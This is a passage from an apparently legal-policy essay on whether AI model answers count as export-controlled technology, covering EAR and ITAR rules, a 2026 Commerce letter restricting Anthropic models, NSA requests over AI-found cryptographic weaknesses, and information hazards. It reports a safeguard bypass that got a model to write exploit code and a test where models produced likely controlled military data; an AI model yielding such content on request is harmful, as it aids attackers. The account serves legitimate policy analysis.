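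The EAR mostly avoid this result because they treat a manuscript as published when its author sends it to co-authors, editors or reviewers, intending the information to become public. Under an older set of official answers, in *15 C.F.R. Supplement No. 1 to Part 734*, a researcher needed no licence to send a paper to a foreign journal, because the rules did not cover technology that the transaction itself would make public. Instruction in a catalogue course has a separate exclusion, according to Stony Brook University's *Regulatory Definitions of Publicly Available, Public Domain, and Published Overview*.

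The objection has more force under the ITAR. University scientists can rely on the fundamental research exclusion, but an independent historian, a journalist or an engineer at a think tank can't. The State Department said in 2015 that such people must get approval before they publish technical data, and Scheindlin declined to stop it from enforcing that view. For defence technology, the burden on scholarship is therefore close to what the department already thinks the law requires, so it doesn't defeat the claim by showing that it leads to an absurd result. The objection is a good reason for courts to protect aggregation, as the Second Circuit did. It is less persuasive for derivation, because an engineer who worked out a new weapon component would need a licence to send the design abroad whether or not a model had helped.

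The scholar's protection under the EAR also has a strange result for AI developers. A lab whose model gives one foreign user a new, controlled answer may have exported it. If the lab posts the same answer on an open website, the information is published and the EAR no longer control it, apart from a few exceptions such as the gun files. Posting the answer would not free it from the ITAR, because in Failla's view posting controlled data on the public internet is itself an export.

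## When a model's answer counts as an export

If a model's answer falls outside the exclusions for public information, the company running the model may need a government licence before a foreigner can read the answer. American export rules can apply even when the reader is in the United States, such as a foreign student in Ohio.

### Technology, release and deemed export

The EAR control *technology*. The law behind them, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, defines this as information "necessary for the development, production or use" of an item, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. For defence articles, the ITAR use the equivalent term *technical data*. Both terms tie information to a particular item, so a lawyer assessing a model's answer has to ask what someone could make or operate with it.

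A *release* happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals controlled information, or when someone gives them that information in speech or writing. A model's written reply easily fits the second description. The EAR also cover the release of source code, the human-readable form of a program, and models write a lot of it.

Sending controlled information out of the United States by any means, including a reply on a website, counts as an *export*. A *deemed export* is a release of controlled information to a foreign person inside the United States. Under the EAR provision quoted in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, it counts as an export to the person's "most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency". The ITAR also count any country where the person used to be a citizen. American citizens, permanent residents and refugees are not foreign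 persons under either set of rules.

Many exports need no licence, because the requirement depends on the item and the destination. The Law Reform Institute's article in Just Security gives the example of a transfer that may need no licence if it goes to a Canadian in Canada but may be prohibited entirely if it goes to a Russian in Russia.

### One answer and three readers

Suppose a lab in California runs a model that works out how to make a radar part, and its answer is more precise than any public document. The answer is specific enough to be controlled, no exclusion applies, and three people ask for it.

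| Reader | What the answer would be | What the lab knows |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer in Brazil who uses the public website | An export to Brazil | An account name and an internet address, either of which could be false |
| A student in Ohio on a visa, now a Brazilian citizen and formerly a Chinese one | A deemed export to Brazil under the EAR, and to both Brazil and China under the ITAR | Usually nothing that distinguishes her from an American user |
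| A Brazilian researcher on a work visa at the lab | A deemed export to Brazil | Her nationality, but perhaps not what an unreleased model can produce |

In the student's case, whether the answer counts as an export depends less on its content than on who gives it to whom. If she became a permanent resident next month, the lab could give her the same answer without exporting anything. If an American classmate asked the question and emailed her the reply, the classmate, not the lab, would have made the deemed export.

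The lab also can't tell in advance which answers need this treatment. Deciding whether information is controlled usually takes an expert hours, according to the Law Reform Institute, but a model replies in seconds. The lab could refuse every question about aerospace, advanced manufacturing and the other fields the rules cover, but engineers and students would then lose much of what they use the model for.

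### Whether the developer is the exporter

The Law Reform Institute argues that the company that deploys a closed model is probably the exporter of its answers. The EAR define the exporter as the person in the United States with the authority "to determine and control the sending of items" out of the country. The foreign user can't be the exporter because they are the recipient. The company decides who may use the model and what safeguards it has, so it has more control over the answer than anyone else in the country. The rules apply to content regardless of who or what wrote it, so it would be no defense that a machine wrote the answer.

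Civil liability for export violations is also strict, which means the government does not have to prove the company knew what it was sending. In the institute's view, a company could be liable even if a user had tricked the model into answering. Strict liability poses a much greater risk to a developer than the Atomic Energy Act's main offences, which depend on what the developer intended or had reason to believe. Criminal export cases still require a wilful violation.

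For a closed model run by its developer, the institute's reading seems more likely than not to be right, but the argument has a weak point. The definition of an exporter suits a manufacturer that decides to ship a part, whereas an AI company decides to run a service and its users decide what to ask. If a foreign engineer uploaded his own radar design and asked the model to find the mistake, he would have supplied most of the controlled information himself, and it would be odd to say that the company had determined what to send. Even so, the definition depends on authority rather than knowledge, and the company could have refused him. It is less clear who the exporter is when another business builds a product on the model and chooses the customers, and the institute limits its claim to companies that both develop and deploy models.

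It also leaves out open weights. Once a foreign user has downloaded a model, nobody in the United States sends the answers, so the government could point only to the release of the weights as an export. Under the EAR, weights that anyone can download would generally count as published. The ITAR would be harder to satisfy. In the copy of those rules on CustomsMobile, the definition of a defence article includes technical data "recorded or stored in any physical form". As with Restricted Data, that wording fits weights that store a controlled document better than weights that a model has to use to derive the answer.

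The ITAR rule on *defence services* could matter more than the one on technical data. It requires approval for these services, which include helping a foreign person to design, make or repair a defence article, even if all the information used is in the public domain. JD Supra's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies* lists unauthorized defence services among the risks for AI companies in the defence industry. If a model guided a foreign engineer through months of work on a missile part, the government might not need to prove that any single answer was new. It would still have to persuade a court that the company had furnished the help, which is difficult if nobody there knew about the conversations.

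### A test of models from four developers

The Law Reform Institute also tested whether models can produce controlled information. It worked with an ITAR expert who had been an analyst for the State Department office that runs the ITAR, assessing whether particular items fell under the rules. They asked publicly available models from four leading American developers about several categories of the US Munitions List, the official list of defence articles. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled technical data in at least one category.

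The testers asked straightforward questions and did not try to bypass the models' safeguards, so a determined user could probably have got more. The institute has not said which categories it tested, because naming them might help people evade the rules. This is a sensible precaution, but it prevents anyone else from repeating the test.

The result has two larger limits. Nobody built anything to check whether the answers were right, and a wrong figure would hardly count as "required for" making a weapon. The article also doesn't explain how the expert decided that the information was not in the public domain, so the models may have recalled some of it from published sources. The test supports the institute's claim that developers have a compliance problem, but it is weak evidence that models can work out military secrets on their own.

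The test also does not show that any developer has broken the law. In 2016 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs the EAR, explained that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release. So even if a model could describe a controlled part, nothing has been exported under the EAR until a foreign person receives the description.

### Why remote use has not usually been an export

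In three advisory opinions cited by Mayer Brown, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS told companies that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export. The cloud-computing industry still relies on these opinions. A foreign customer receives the result of running the program, but never the program itself. By the same reasoning, someone who chats with a model has not received its weights.

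This is a strong objection to treating access to a model as an export, but it does not cover every answer. The law firm Wiley says in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS's position depends on the foreign user not receiving any code, licence key or controlled technology. The radar answer is controlled technology, so the lab would not meet that condition. Unlike an accounting program, which returns the customer's own figures, a model can return technical information that the customer never had.

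In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote use of items covered by the EAR. Supporters of the traditional view argue that Congress would not need the bill if BIS already had that power. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt, and the Senate had not passed this one when Mayer Brown discussed it at the end of June. Even if the bill became law, it would mainly affect who may use a controlled system, and the status of an individual answer would still depend on what the answer contained.

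### The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic

The government tested the limits of these rules in June 2026. On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

On the afternoon of June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own employees, could access either model. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to the Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that the company had about 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable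 way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The letter was an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence for something. Such letters take effect at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally requires. BIS had often sent them to chip companies about particular Chinese customers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) called the breadth of this one unprecedented. The letter came ten days after President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary system for reviewing advanced models before release. HSF Kramer (2026) points out that the order expressly created no licensing requirement.

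Officials acted after Amazon researchers reported a way round Fable 5's safeguards. The two sides disagreed sharply about how serious it was. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the researchers got the model to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and reported that all of them could produce the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it (*How Amazon and the White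 House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

Anthropic, which had shown Moussouris the report, had an obvious interest in playing it down. But its claim about the other models is specific enough for outsiders to check, and the government published no evidence against it. If the claim is right, the bypass gave an attacker little or no uplift, though the order could still have been rational. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes controlling only what a model adds to existing capabilities from controlling any sensitive capability, however common. He thinks there is a serious argument for the second policy, since nobody can recall a capability after it has spread. That policy would also cover nearly every advanced model, whereas Lutnick's letter covered only Anthropic's.

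That selectiveness made some observers suspicious, because the company was already fighting the Pentagon in court over its designation as a supply-chain risk. On June 18 four members of Congress, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions. In *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked whether unrestricted models had the same capability and whether the department had evaluated all models against the same standard.

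On June 23, Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian developers had lost access to Fable 5, sued the government in Washington. Three days later, Lutnick let a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5. Anthropic's own foreign employees could also use it. Fable 5 remained restricted. Lutnick reserved the right to adjust the requirements "should circumstances change", according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

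Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the next day. By then, the company had trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refused more harmless programming requests. It also promised the government earlier access to future models and faster warnings about serious bypasses. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the dispute to let it collect users' nationalities, which would make a narrower shutdown possible next time.

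### The legal grounds for the letter

Lutnick relied on two provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other, section 744.22 of the EAR, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China and Russia. Such agencies would obviously want a model that finds software vulnerabilities, but it is hard to see why that risk justified a ban on Canadian programmers. Harvard Law Review notes that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

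Both provisions also apply only if something is exported. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, listed three things the government might be trying to control: the model's weights, its dangerous outputs, or any use of it. The weights are the clearest example of technology, but they never leave Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would affect only some of its staff. A control on outputs would affect users, but only for answers containing information necessary for a controlled item. A control on all use would affect everyone, and it is the hardest to reconcile with BIS's advisory opinions.

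The letter, which Bloomberg published on June 16, covered the models themselves and any access to them. It named no controlled item that the models' answers would help someone make.

The department might have defended its position by pointing to distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains a new one on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese labs of this. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model's ability, access starts to resemble transferring the model. *Harvard Law Review* counters with a comparison to object code, a program's machine instructions. A skilled person can sometimes work backwards from object code to source code, yet the EAR do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export of the source code. In the past, then, the possibility of laborious extraction has not been enough to create a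 deemed export.

Anthropic or its customers would have had a good case on the text of the rules, but they might still have lost. Cremean (2025) argues that courts generally uphold agencies' export decisions, and the Export Control Reform Act exempts those decisions from the statute people usually use to challenge federal agencies. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. Lutnick withdrew the controls, which removed most of what Legion was complaining about, so a court has had little reason to decide whether access to a model is an export.

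### What the June letter means for individual answers

The letter is poor evidence that a model's answers are exports, because the government did not rely on that theory. Officials could have argued that Fable 5's exploit code was controlled under the EAR, which already cover some technology for developing software that breaks into computers. They would then have had to identify the answer, explain why it was controlled, and respond to Anthropic's point that other models gave the same one. They avoided this by requiring a licence for the whole model.

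The episode shows how the government might act if a model began to rederive restricted knowledge. Nobody can list every dangerous answer in advance, so officials who distrust a model's safeguards may find it simpler to restrict the model itself. The practical risk for a developer may then be a sudden order affecting every user, rather than a fine for one reply to the engineer in Brazil.

The agencies have said very little about outputs. The Law Reform Institute complained before the June letter that neither BIS nor its State Department counterpart had issued authoritative guidance on them, and neither appears to have done so since. In November 2026, BIS issued a new rule that requires a licence to supply advanced chips if the supplier knows that a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. In its announcement,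 BIS (2026) mentioned remote access to chips and servers but not models' answers.

The same rule formally abolished the export classification for model weights that the Biden administration created in January 2025, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports. It also deals with remote use by restricting the supply of chips, so BIS did not have to claim that remote use was itself an export. This is more cautious than Lutnick's approach in June.

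The Law Reform Institute wants the agencies to concentrate on the most sensitive technologies and accept that no filter will catch everything. It also wants them to consider whether foreign models give the same answers, since a rule that binds only American companies would achieve little if users could switch to a Chinese model. These proposals are sensible, but the last one needs care because someone has to ask a foreign model a question to learn whether it gives the same controlled answer, and the question may reveal what the government is worried about.

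### Models used inside the lab

Employees often have access to a model before the public does, sometimes without the safeguards that the public version will have. Many AI researchers in the United States are foreign nationals, so a lab could make a deemed export in its own office without anyone noticing. The lab would have less excuse than with an anonymous user, because it knows its employees' nationalities.

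Universities and defence companies manage this risk with a *technology control plan*, which sets out written rules on who may see which controlled information. The Law Reform Institute suggests that AI labs adopt such plans. A lab would log employees' prompts to its internal models and the models' replies, check staff before giving them access, secure its computers and building, train people in export rules, and run regular audits. The institute thinks this could greatly reduce the risk without excluding foreign researchers.

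The plans would work less well for a model than for documents. A defence company knows which drawings are controlled and can keep them from particular employees, but a lab may not know that its model can produce a controlled answer until such an employee has read it. The log would then record the deemed export without having prevented it. The lab could do better by having American staff test a new model in the most sensitive fields first and then restricting those subjects for everyone else, though this would miss any controlled answers the staff hadn't thought to test for.

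Excluding all foreign staff would be simpler, but the June letter showed the drawback. Rozenshtein warned that such a control might keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. Lutnick seems to have accepted at least part of this argument, since he let Anthropic's foreign employees return to Mythos 5 before he lifted the other restrictions.

### Help with foreign nuclear programmes

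Civil nuclear technology has its own export rules, which the Department of Energy issues under the Atomic Energy Act as 10 CFR Part 810. They apply to Americans who directly or indirectly help produce special nuclear material abroad, for example by advising on a reactor, an enrichment plant or the reprocessing of used fuel. The information does not have to be secret. The department gives general permission for most such help to several dozen listed countries, but help to other countries usually needs specific approval from the Secretary of Energy. The rules can also apply when someone in the United States shares the technology with a foreign national.

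Part 810 covers assistance as well as documents, and it defines assistance to include instruction, training and consulting. A model that helped a foreign engineer diagnose a fault in an enrichment plant would be doing something very like consulting. To apply Part 810 to that help, the government would have to treat it as the company's, as it would under the ITAR's rule on defence services.

The rules exclude publicly available information and technology and the results of fundamental research. A textbook account of how a reactor works therefore needs no approval, whichever country the reader is in. A model's diagnosis of a fault at a particular plant would be harder to fit within the exclusion, because nobody would have published it. Restricted Data would raise the separate problems of the born-secret doctrine, which permission under Part 810 would not solve.

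### European and British rules

The European Union's main dual-use export rules, Regulation 2021/821, cover sending controlled technology outside the EU electronically and making it available online to people outside the EU. A European lab whose model gave the radar answer to an engineer in Brazil could therefore have exported it, much as an American lab could. Like the American rules, the regulation excludes information in the public domain and basic scientific research.

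The EU has no general equivalent of the deemed export for people inside its territory, so a Brazilian student in Munich could usually read the answer without a licence. Exceptions cover technical assistance connected with weapons of mass destruction and some military uses, and these can apply when the person receiving the help is only visiting the EU.

Britain also looks mainly at whether technology leaves the country, rather than at the recipient's nationality. It does restrict transfers within the country if the sender knows someone will use the technology abroad for weapons of mass destruction. The government separately vets many foreign researchers in sensitive subjects before they start work.

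An AI company could not avoid the American rules by moving its Brazilian researcher to London. If a server in California generated the radar answer, sending it to her would be an export from the United States, even if British law allowed her to share it with everyone in the office.

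## The cryptographic weaknesses AI labs found in 2026

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The researchers had been testing unreleased models, and the companies told the US government before they told the public. Neither company has said what the weaknesses are. The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks codes for the United States and protects the government's communications. If it already knew about these weaknesses, the labs had worked out a state secret without a leak. The public record does not show whether the NSA or any other agency knew.

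### From private reports to a public warning

Most of what is known about the early months comes from journalists. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (interstice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reposts an Axios article about private talks between the labs and the Trump administration that began in the summer. Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help to break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Officials asked them to pause, partly because they feared China might steal the work. Axios named no sources for this and did not know whether all three labs had agreed.

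On December 6, Reuters reported that all three labs had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, citing two unnamed people (Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). Google's work had almost stopped in November, and one of the two people said that Anthropic's had been on hold since October. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) lists two similar earlier reports. The Information wrote that OpenAI had kept its models from doing such work, and The New York Times wrote that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause. The pauses are likely real because the outlets agree, though their reporters may have spoken to the same few people.

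On November 30, Anthropic published research on lattices, the mathematics behind several of the new post-quantum cryptography standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) notes that the company had shared these results privately earlier that month. Many people later confused this research with the secret findings, but the companies say the two are unrelated.

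The official account starts on December 2, when the NSA and two other federal cybersecurity offices said in a joint statement that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The offices saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately told operators of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. Eight technology companies endorsed the government's advice. Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematical cryptographer, told Paoletto (*Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*) that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare". On December 3, British officials confirmed that there was an undisclosed discovery, according to a report in The Register quoted by Tsai (*NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, 2026).

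The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets civilian cryptography standards, also responded on December 3, saying it had assessed the research reported by Anthropic and remained confident in its post-quantum standards (NIST, 2026). But Soghoian (2026) points out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that this statement seems to refer to the published lattice papers, not the secret findings.

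In a joint statement published on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI said that their findings do not affect the post-quantum standards, and that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. They had also restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

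The companies neither announced a pause nor denied one. They wrote that they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release, which suggests that some work continues. That could still be consistent with the Reuters report, since a lab can stop looking for new attacks but keep testing models on known ones.

Reuters' two sources also described rules that the NSA was considering:

- People in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work.
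- The NSA would get a first look at any significant findings.
- Labs would limit commercial users' ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.

The NSA had shown these proposals to the companies, but Reuters could not establish whether they would be formal requirements, how widely they would apply or who would enforce them. Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech & Security* (2026) called them a directive the NSA had already issued, whereas Reuters described only requests to pause and rules under discussion.

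### Whether the labs rediscovered a secret

The companies say each found weaknesses without the other, which would make this independent discovery. It was rederivation only if some agency had already found the same weaknesses and kept them secret. That is plausible, because GCHQ had public-key cryptography years before the academics who published it. Soghoian adds that the NSA claims to employ more mathematicians than anyone else in the United States, and that outsiders know almost nothing about its codebreaking since the Second World War.

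The NSA's behaviour doesn't show whether it already knew about the weaknesses. It would want the labs to keep quiet if it had been using them to read other countries' messages, but also if it had just learned of them and feared that an enemy might use them first. In both cases it would also have reason to move American systems to new ciphers quickly, since a third company may soon find what two have already found.

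The labs may not know whether their findings match classified knowledge, since an official who confirmed a match would disclose a secret. Lab staff with clearances could perhaps be told, but they couldn't repeat the answer. Historians could compare dates if the agency ever opened its files, but for now the companies are also withholding their dates.

How the labs reached their results is also unclear. A model could derive a mathematical weakness from public papers, as the 3SUM proof showed. But the companies credited their researchers and did not say how much the models had contributed. Without knowing the methods, outsiders cannot rule out that an obscure paper already contained the main step.

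If the NSA did know, the public has reason to complain. Soghoian argues that an earlier warning could have avoided a rushed and expensive change of ciphers. The government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to reveal security flaws it discovers, but he thinks the process favours secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography.

### The legal powers that might apply

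No law like the Atomic Energy Act covers ciphers, so a cryptographic discovery is not classified from the moment it is made. The government would need another basis to restrict what the labs found.

| Power | What the government would need | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classification | It owns or controls the finding, or had the lab produce it | The official statements mention no contract for the work |
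| Export control | The finding is technology for a controlled item, and a foreign person is to receive it | Labs employ foreign researchers, but nobody has said who saw the findings |
| Invention Secrecy Act | Someone has applied for a patent that discloses the finding | No known application |
| Voluntary agreement | The lab's consent, without unlawful threats | The companies acknowledge consulting officials, but not on what terms |

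Under the ownership condition in Executive Order 13526, ordinary classification probably doesn't apply to the labs' own notes unless they did the work for an agency. Reporting the discovery to the NSA doesn't change that, because the order defines control as the originating agency's power to regulate access to information. A source in the Geo News story said that some foreign cryptographers might have their own work classified and lose access to it, but under the order the government would first have to acquire that work.

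Prosecutors might also invoke Section 798 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, which makes it a crime for anyone, including a private citizen, to knowingly publish classified information about American codes or codebreaking. The law defines classified information by whether an agency has designated it for limited distribution, and does not mention ownership. An agency might therefore try to designate a lab's finding and then warn the lab not to publish it. Using the law against people who had worked out the information for themselves would be bold, and would raise the same First Amendment problems as the order against *The Progressive*.

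The Commerce and State Departments control exports, so the NSA would have to persuade one of them to act. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) already cover some products for defeating encryption and the technology needed to develop them. Working attack software could fall under those controls. A proof that some problem is easier than mathematicians believed is further from any product, and a lab could argue that it isn't "necessary" for making one. If the controls applied, showing the proof to a foreign colleague in California could be a deemed export, though the EAR generally wouldn't apply once the proof was published.

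The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 is unusual because it can silence an inventor who has no connection with the government. The Patent and Trademark Office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the Office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret, for up to a year at a time, with no limit on renewals. An inventor who deliberately breaks the order can go to prison for two years. An inventor who obeys it can claim compensation.

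The Act applies only when there is a patent application, so it doesn't cover a lab that writes up an attack as a paper or keeps it secret. A lab would also have little reason to apply, since nobody can patent mathematics as such. The Act would matter more if a company tried to patent a repaired cipher and explained in the application what was wrong with the old one.

A voluntary agreement doesn't depend on any of these facts, and it is consistent with what the companies have said. But they may not have felt free to refuse. In June, the Commerce Department had given Anthropic about 90 minutes to cut off foreign users of two models. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may try to persuade private parties but may not suppress speech by threatening to punish them. A lab that wanted to challenge the NSA's request would need evidence of such a threat.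 OpenAI would have trouble showing that it was coerced, because its chief executive, Sam Altman, has publicly supported the government's role.

### The dispute of 1977 to 1981

The NSA had asked private cryptographers for restraint before. In July 1977, Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional society that published much of the new academic work on cryptography. He warned that discussing cryptography at an international meeting could break the ITAR, which then covered it. Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters soon discovered that he worked for the NSA. The agency said he had acted on his own, and a Senate inquiry agreed.

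The letter still frightened people. Stanford's lawyers told Martin Hellman that the university would defend him if he were prosecuted, but that they were less sure it would defend his students. At a conference that October, Hellman presented two students' papers himself while the students stood beside him. Nobody was prosecuted. In May 1978, Justice Department lawyers advised the White House that it was unconstitutional to use the ITAR to stop private scientists from disclosing their own cryptographic ideas. Their opinion did not bind the courts, but it made a prosecution much less likely.

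The government used the Invention Secrecy Act that spring. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received a secrecy order for an encryption device he had tried to patent. Inventors in Seattle, led by Carl Nicolai, received one for a voice scrambler. They complained to the press, and Davida's chancellor took up his case. The government lifted both orders before the end of the year.

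Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, who became the NSA's director in 1977, told the journal *Science* in 1978 that he wanted the kind of authority over cryptology that the Department of Energy has over nuclear information. That would have made ciphers secret from the moment they were created, and Congress never agreed to it. In a speech in January 1979, he appealed directly to researchers, arguing that open research could lead foreign governments to improve their ciphers and could expose weaknesses in American ones.

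The American Council on Education, which represents universities, then brought together mathematicians, computer scientists, university officials and the NSA's general counsel. In February 1981 the group recommended a trial of voluntary prepublication review:

1. An author sent the NSA a manuscript on cryptography before publishing it.
2. The NSA read it promptly and asked for any changes, deletions or delays, giving its reasons as far as secrecy allowed.
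3. If the author objected, a committee of five could consider the dispute and make a recommendation. The NSA's director chose two members, and the president's science adviser chose the other three from names put forward by the National Academy of Sciences.
4. The author could publish anyway.

The committee was the cleverest part of the plan, because outsiders whom the scientists trusted could hear secret reasons that the author could not. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. He thought restrictions would leave civilian systems less secure, and that the NSA had not shown that it needed the review.

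Some researchers sent the NSA their papers, and it rarely objected. But the scheme relied on goodwill, and the field was growing quickly, much of it outside the United States. The government also lost some of that goodwill in 1987, when the Patent Office issued a secrecy order to Adi Shamir and two colleagues in Israel. They were not Americans, had done the work abroad and had already presented it at conferences. Officials withdrew the order soon after researchers protested.

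In 1989, the NSA opposed but could not prevent publication of a paper on new ciphers by Ralph Merkle, one of the students whose work Hellman had presented in 1977. Merkle's employer, Xerox, held the paper back, but John Gilmore, a programmer who had obtained a copy, posted it on the internet. The government did not prosecute him. Over the following years, authors increasingly put their papers online without asking anyone, and the review gradually fell out of use.

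The NSA's reported proposals would go well beyond the 1981 scheme. A clearance rule would decide who could do the research, whereas the old review began only once an author had something to publish. There is also no sign of an independent committee to settle disputes. But the agency's task is easier in one respect. In 1981 it needed the cooperation of many academics, whose careers depended on publishing, while in 2026 it can make its request to three companies, none of which has an obvious reason to publish an attack on its own customers' security. Academics who rely on those companies' models might find them less useful for cryptography without having agreed to this.

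### Whether restraint would stop anyone else

Altman said on a podcast on December 6 that encryption was "a little bit of special case" because the government's interest in it was so strong. He thought officials were right to decide how such work is done and "who sees what when". The case for this is that a company can't weigh all the consequences of disclosure, because it doesn't know things the NSA might, such as which military systems still use a weak cipher or which foreign governments are close to finding the same flaw.

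However, the NSA has a conflict of interest, because it also benefits from weak ciphers. Castro (2026) recalls in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* how the agency secretly influenced a public standard for generating cryptographic keys, which NIST withdrew after the Snowden leaks of 2013. If the agency saw every discovery first, it would have time to exploit a flaw before anyone repaired it. Soghoian wants people from outside the intelligence agencies to take part in decisions to keep such flaws secret.

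Castro also argues that open research finds mistakes that governments miss. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that would have let the government recover users' keys. The computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in it, and the government eventually abandoned the plan. This example is a good argument for letting outsiders test new systems. It is less persuasive for ciphers that are already widely used, because announcing a flaw helps attackers until the cipher is replaced.

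Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer at MIT, separates the question of how to disclose weaknesses from whether to keep looking for them, while Altman's remarks treat the two as one. Her article *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (Goldwasser, 2026) favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, since nobody can assume that discoveries will stay in one country or a few labs. A lab could follow her advice by continuing to search for weaknesses while telling only the people who need to fix them. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her article in their joint statement, but if both had paused this research, they had gone against her advice.

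Soghoian told Reuters that the NSA's effort was bound to fail because foreign companies would do the research instead. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. He is surely right in the long run, but a temporary monopoly can still be valuable. IBM and the NSA, for example, kept differential cryptanalysis out of the open literature for about sixteen years. It is unclear how long such a secret would last now that AI models can search for it.

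One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. That lag is in general ability, so a Chinese lab wouldn't necessarily find the same weakness 90 days later. It would also have to look in the right place and use enough computing power. Even so, 90 days is short compared with the time needed to replace the ciphers. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish replacing them in their own systems in the first half of 2027. For federal agencies, *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that an executive order from June set deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems and 2035 for the rest. The administration says it has since sped up the work, but a pause that lasted until everyone had replaced the ciphers would still take years, and foreign labs would have to observe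 it too.

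## Information hazards and the case for withholding true information

Anthropic and OpenAI kept their cryptographic methods secret although no law clearly required it. Scientists who find something dangerous often have to decide for themselves whether to withhold it, and many use the idea of information hazards to think about that decision. In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A flawed bomb design from a model might injure the person who tries to build it, but it would not be an information hazard under this definition because the information is false.

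Bostrom listed many types of hazard, four of which matter most for restricted knowledge.

| Type | What creates the risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data hazard | Specific details | A blueprint for a hydrogen bomb |
| Idea hazard | A general idea, without the details | The idea that fission could power a bomb |
| Attention hazard | Pointing to something already known | A debate about defending against one kind of attack, which shows attackers what defenders fear |
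| Template hazard | An example that others can copy | The way a small team organised a successful weapons project |

The template example extends Bostrom's idea, since he was thinking of bad role models and working methods that a rival firm might imitate.

A lab that hides its model's answer can still create some of these hazards. If it announces only that the model worked out a certain secret from public documents, it has released no data, but every reader now knows that public documents are enough.

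### How the norm differs from the law

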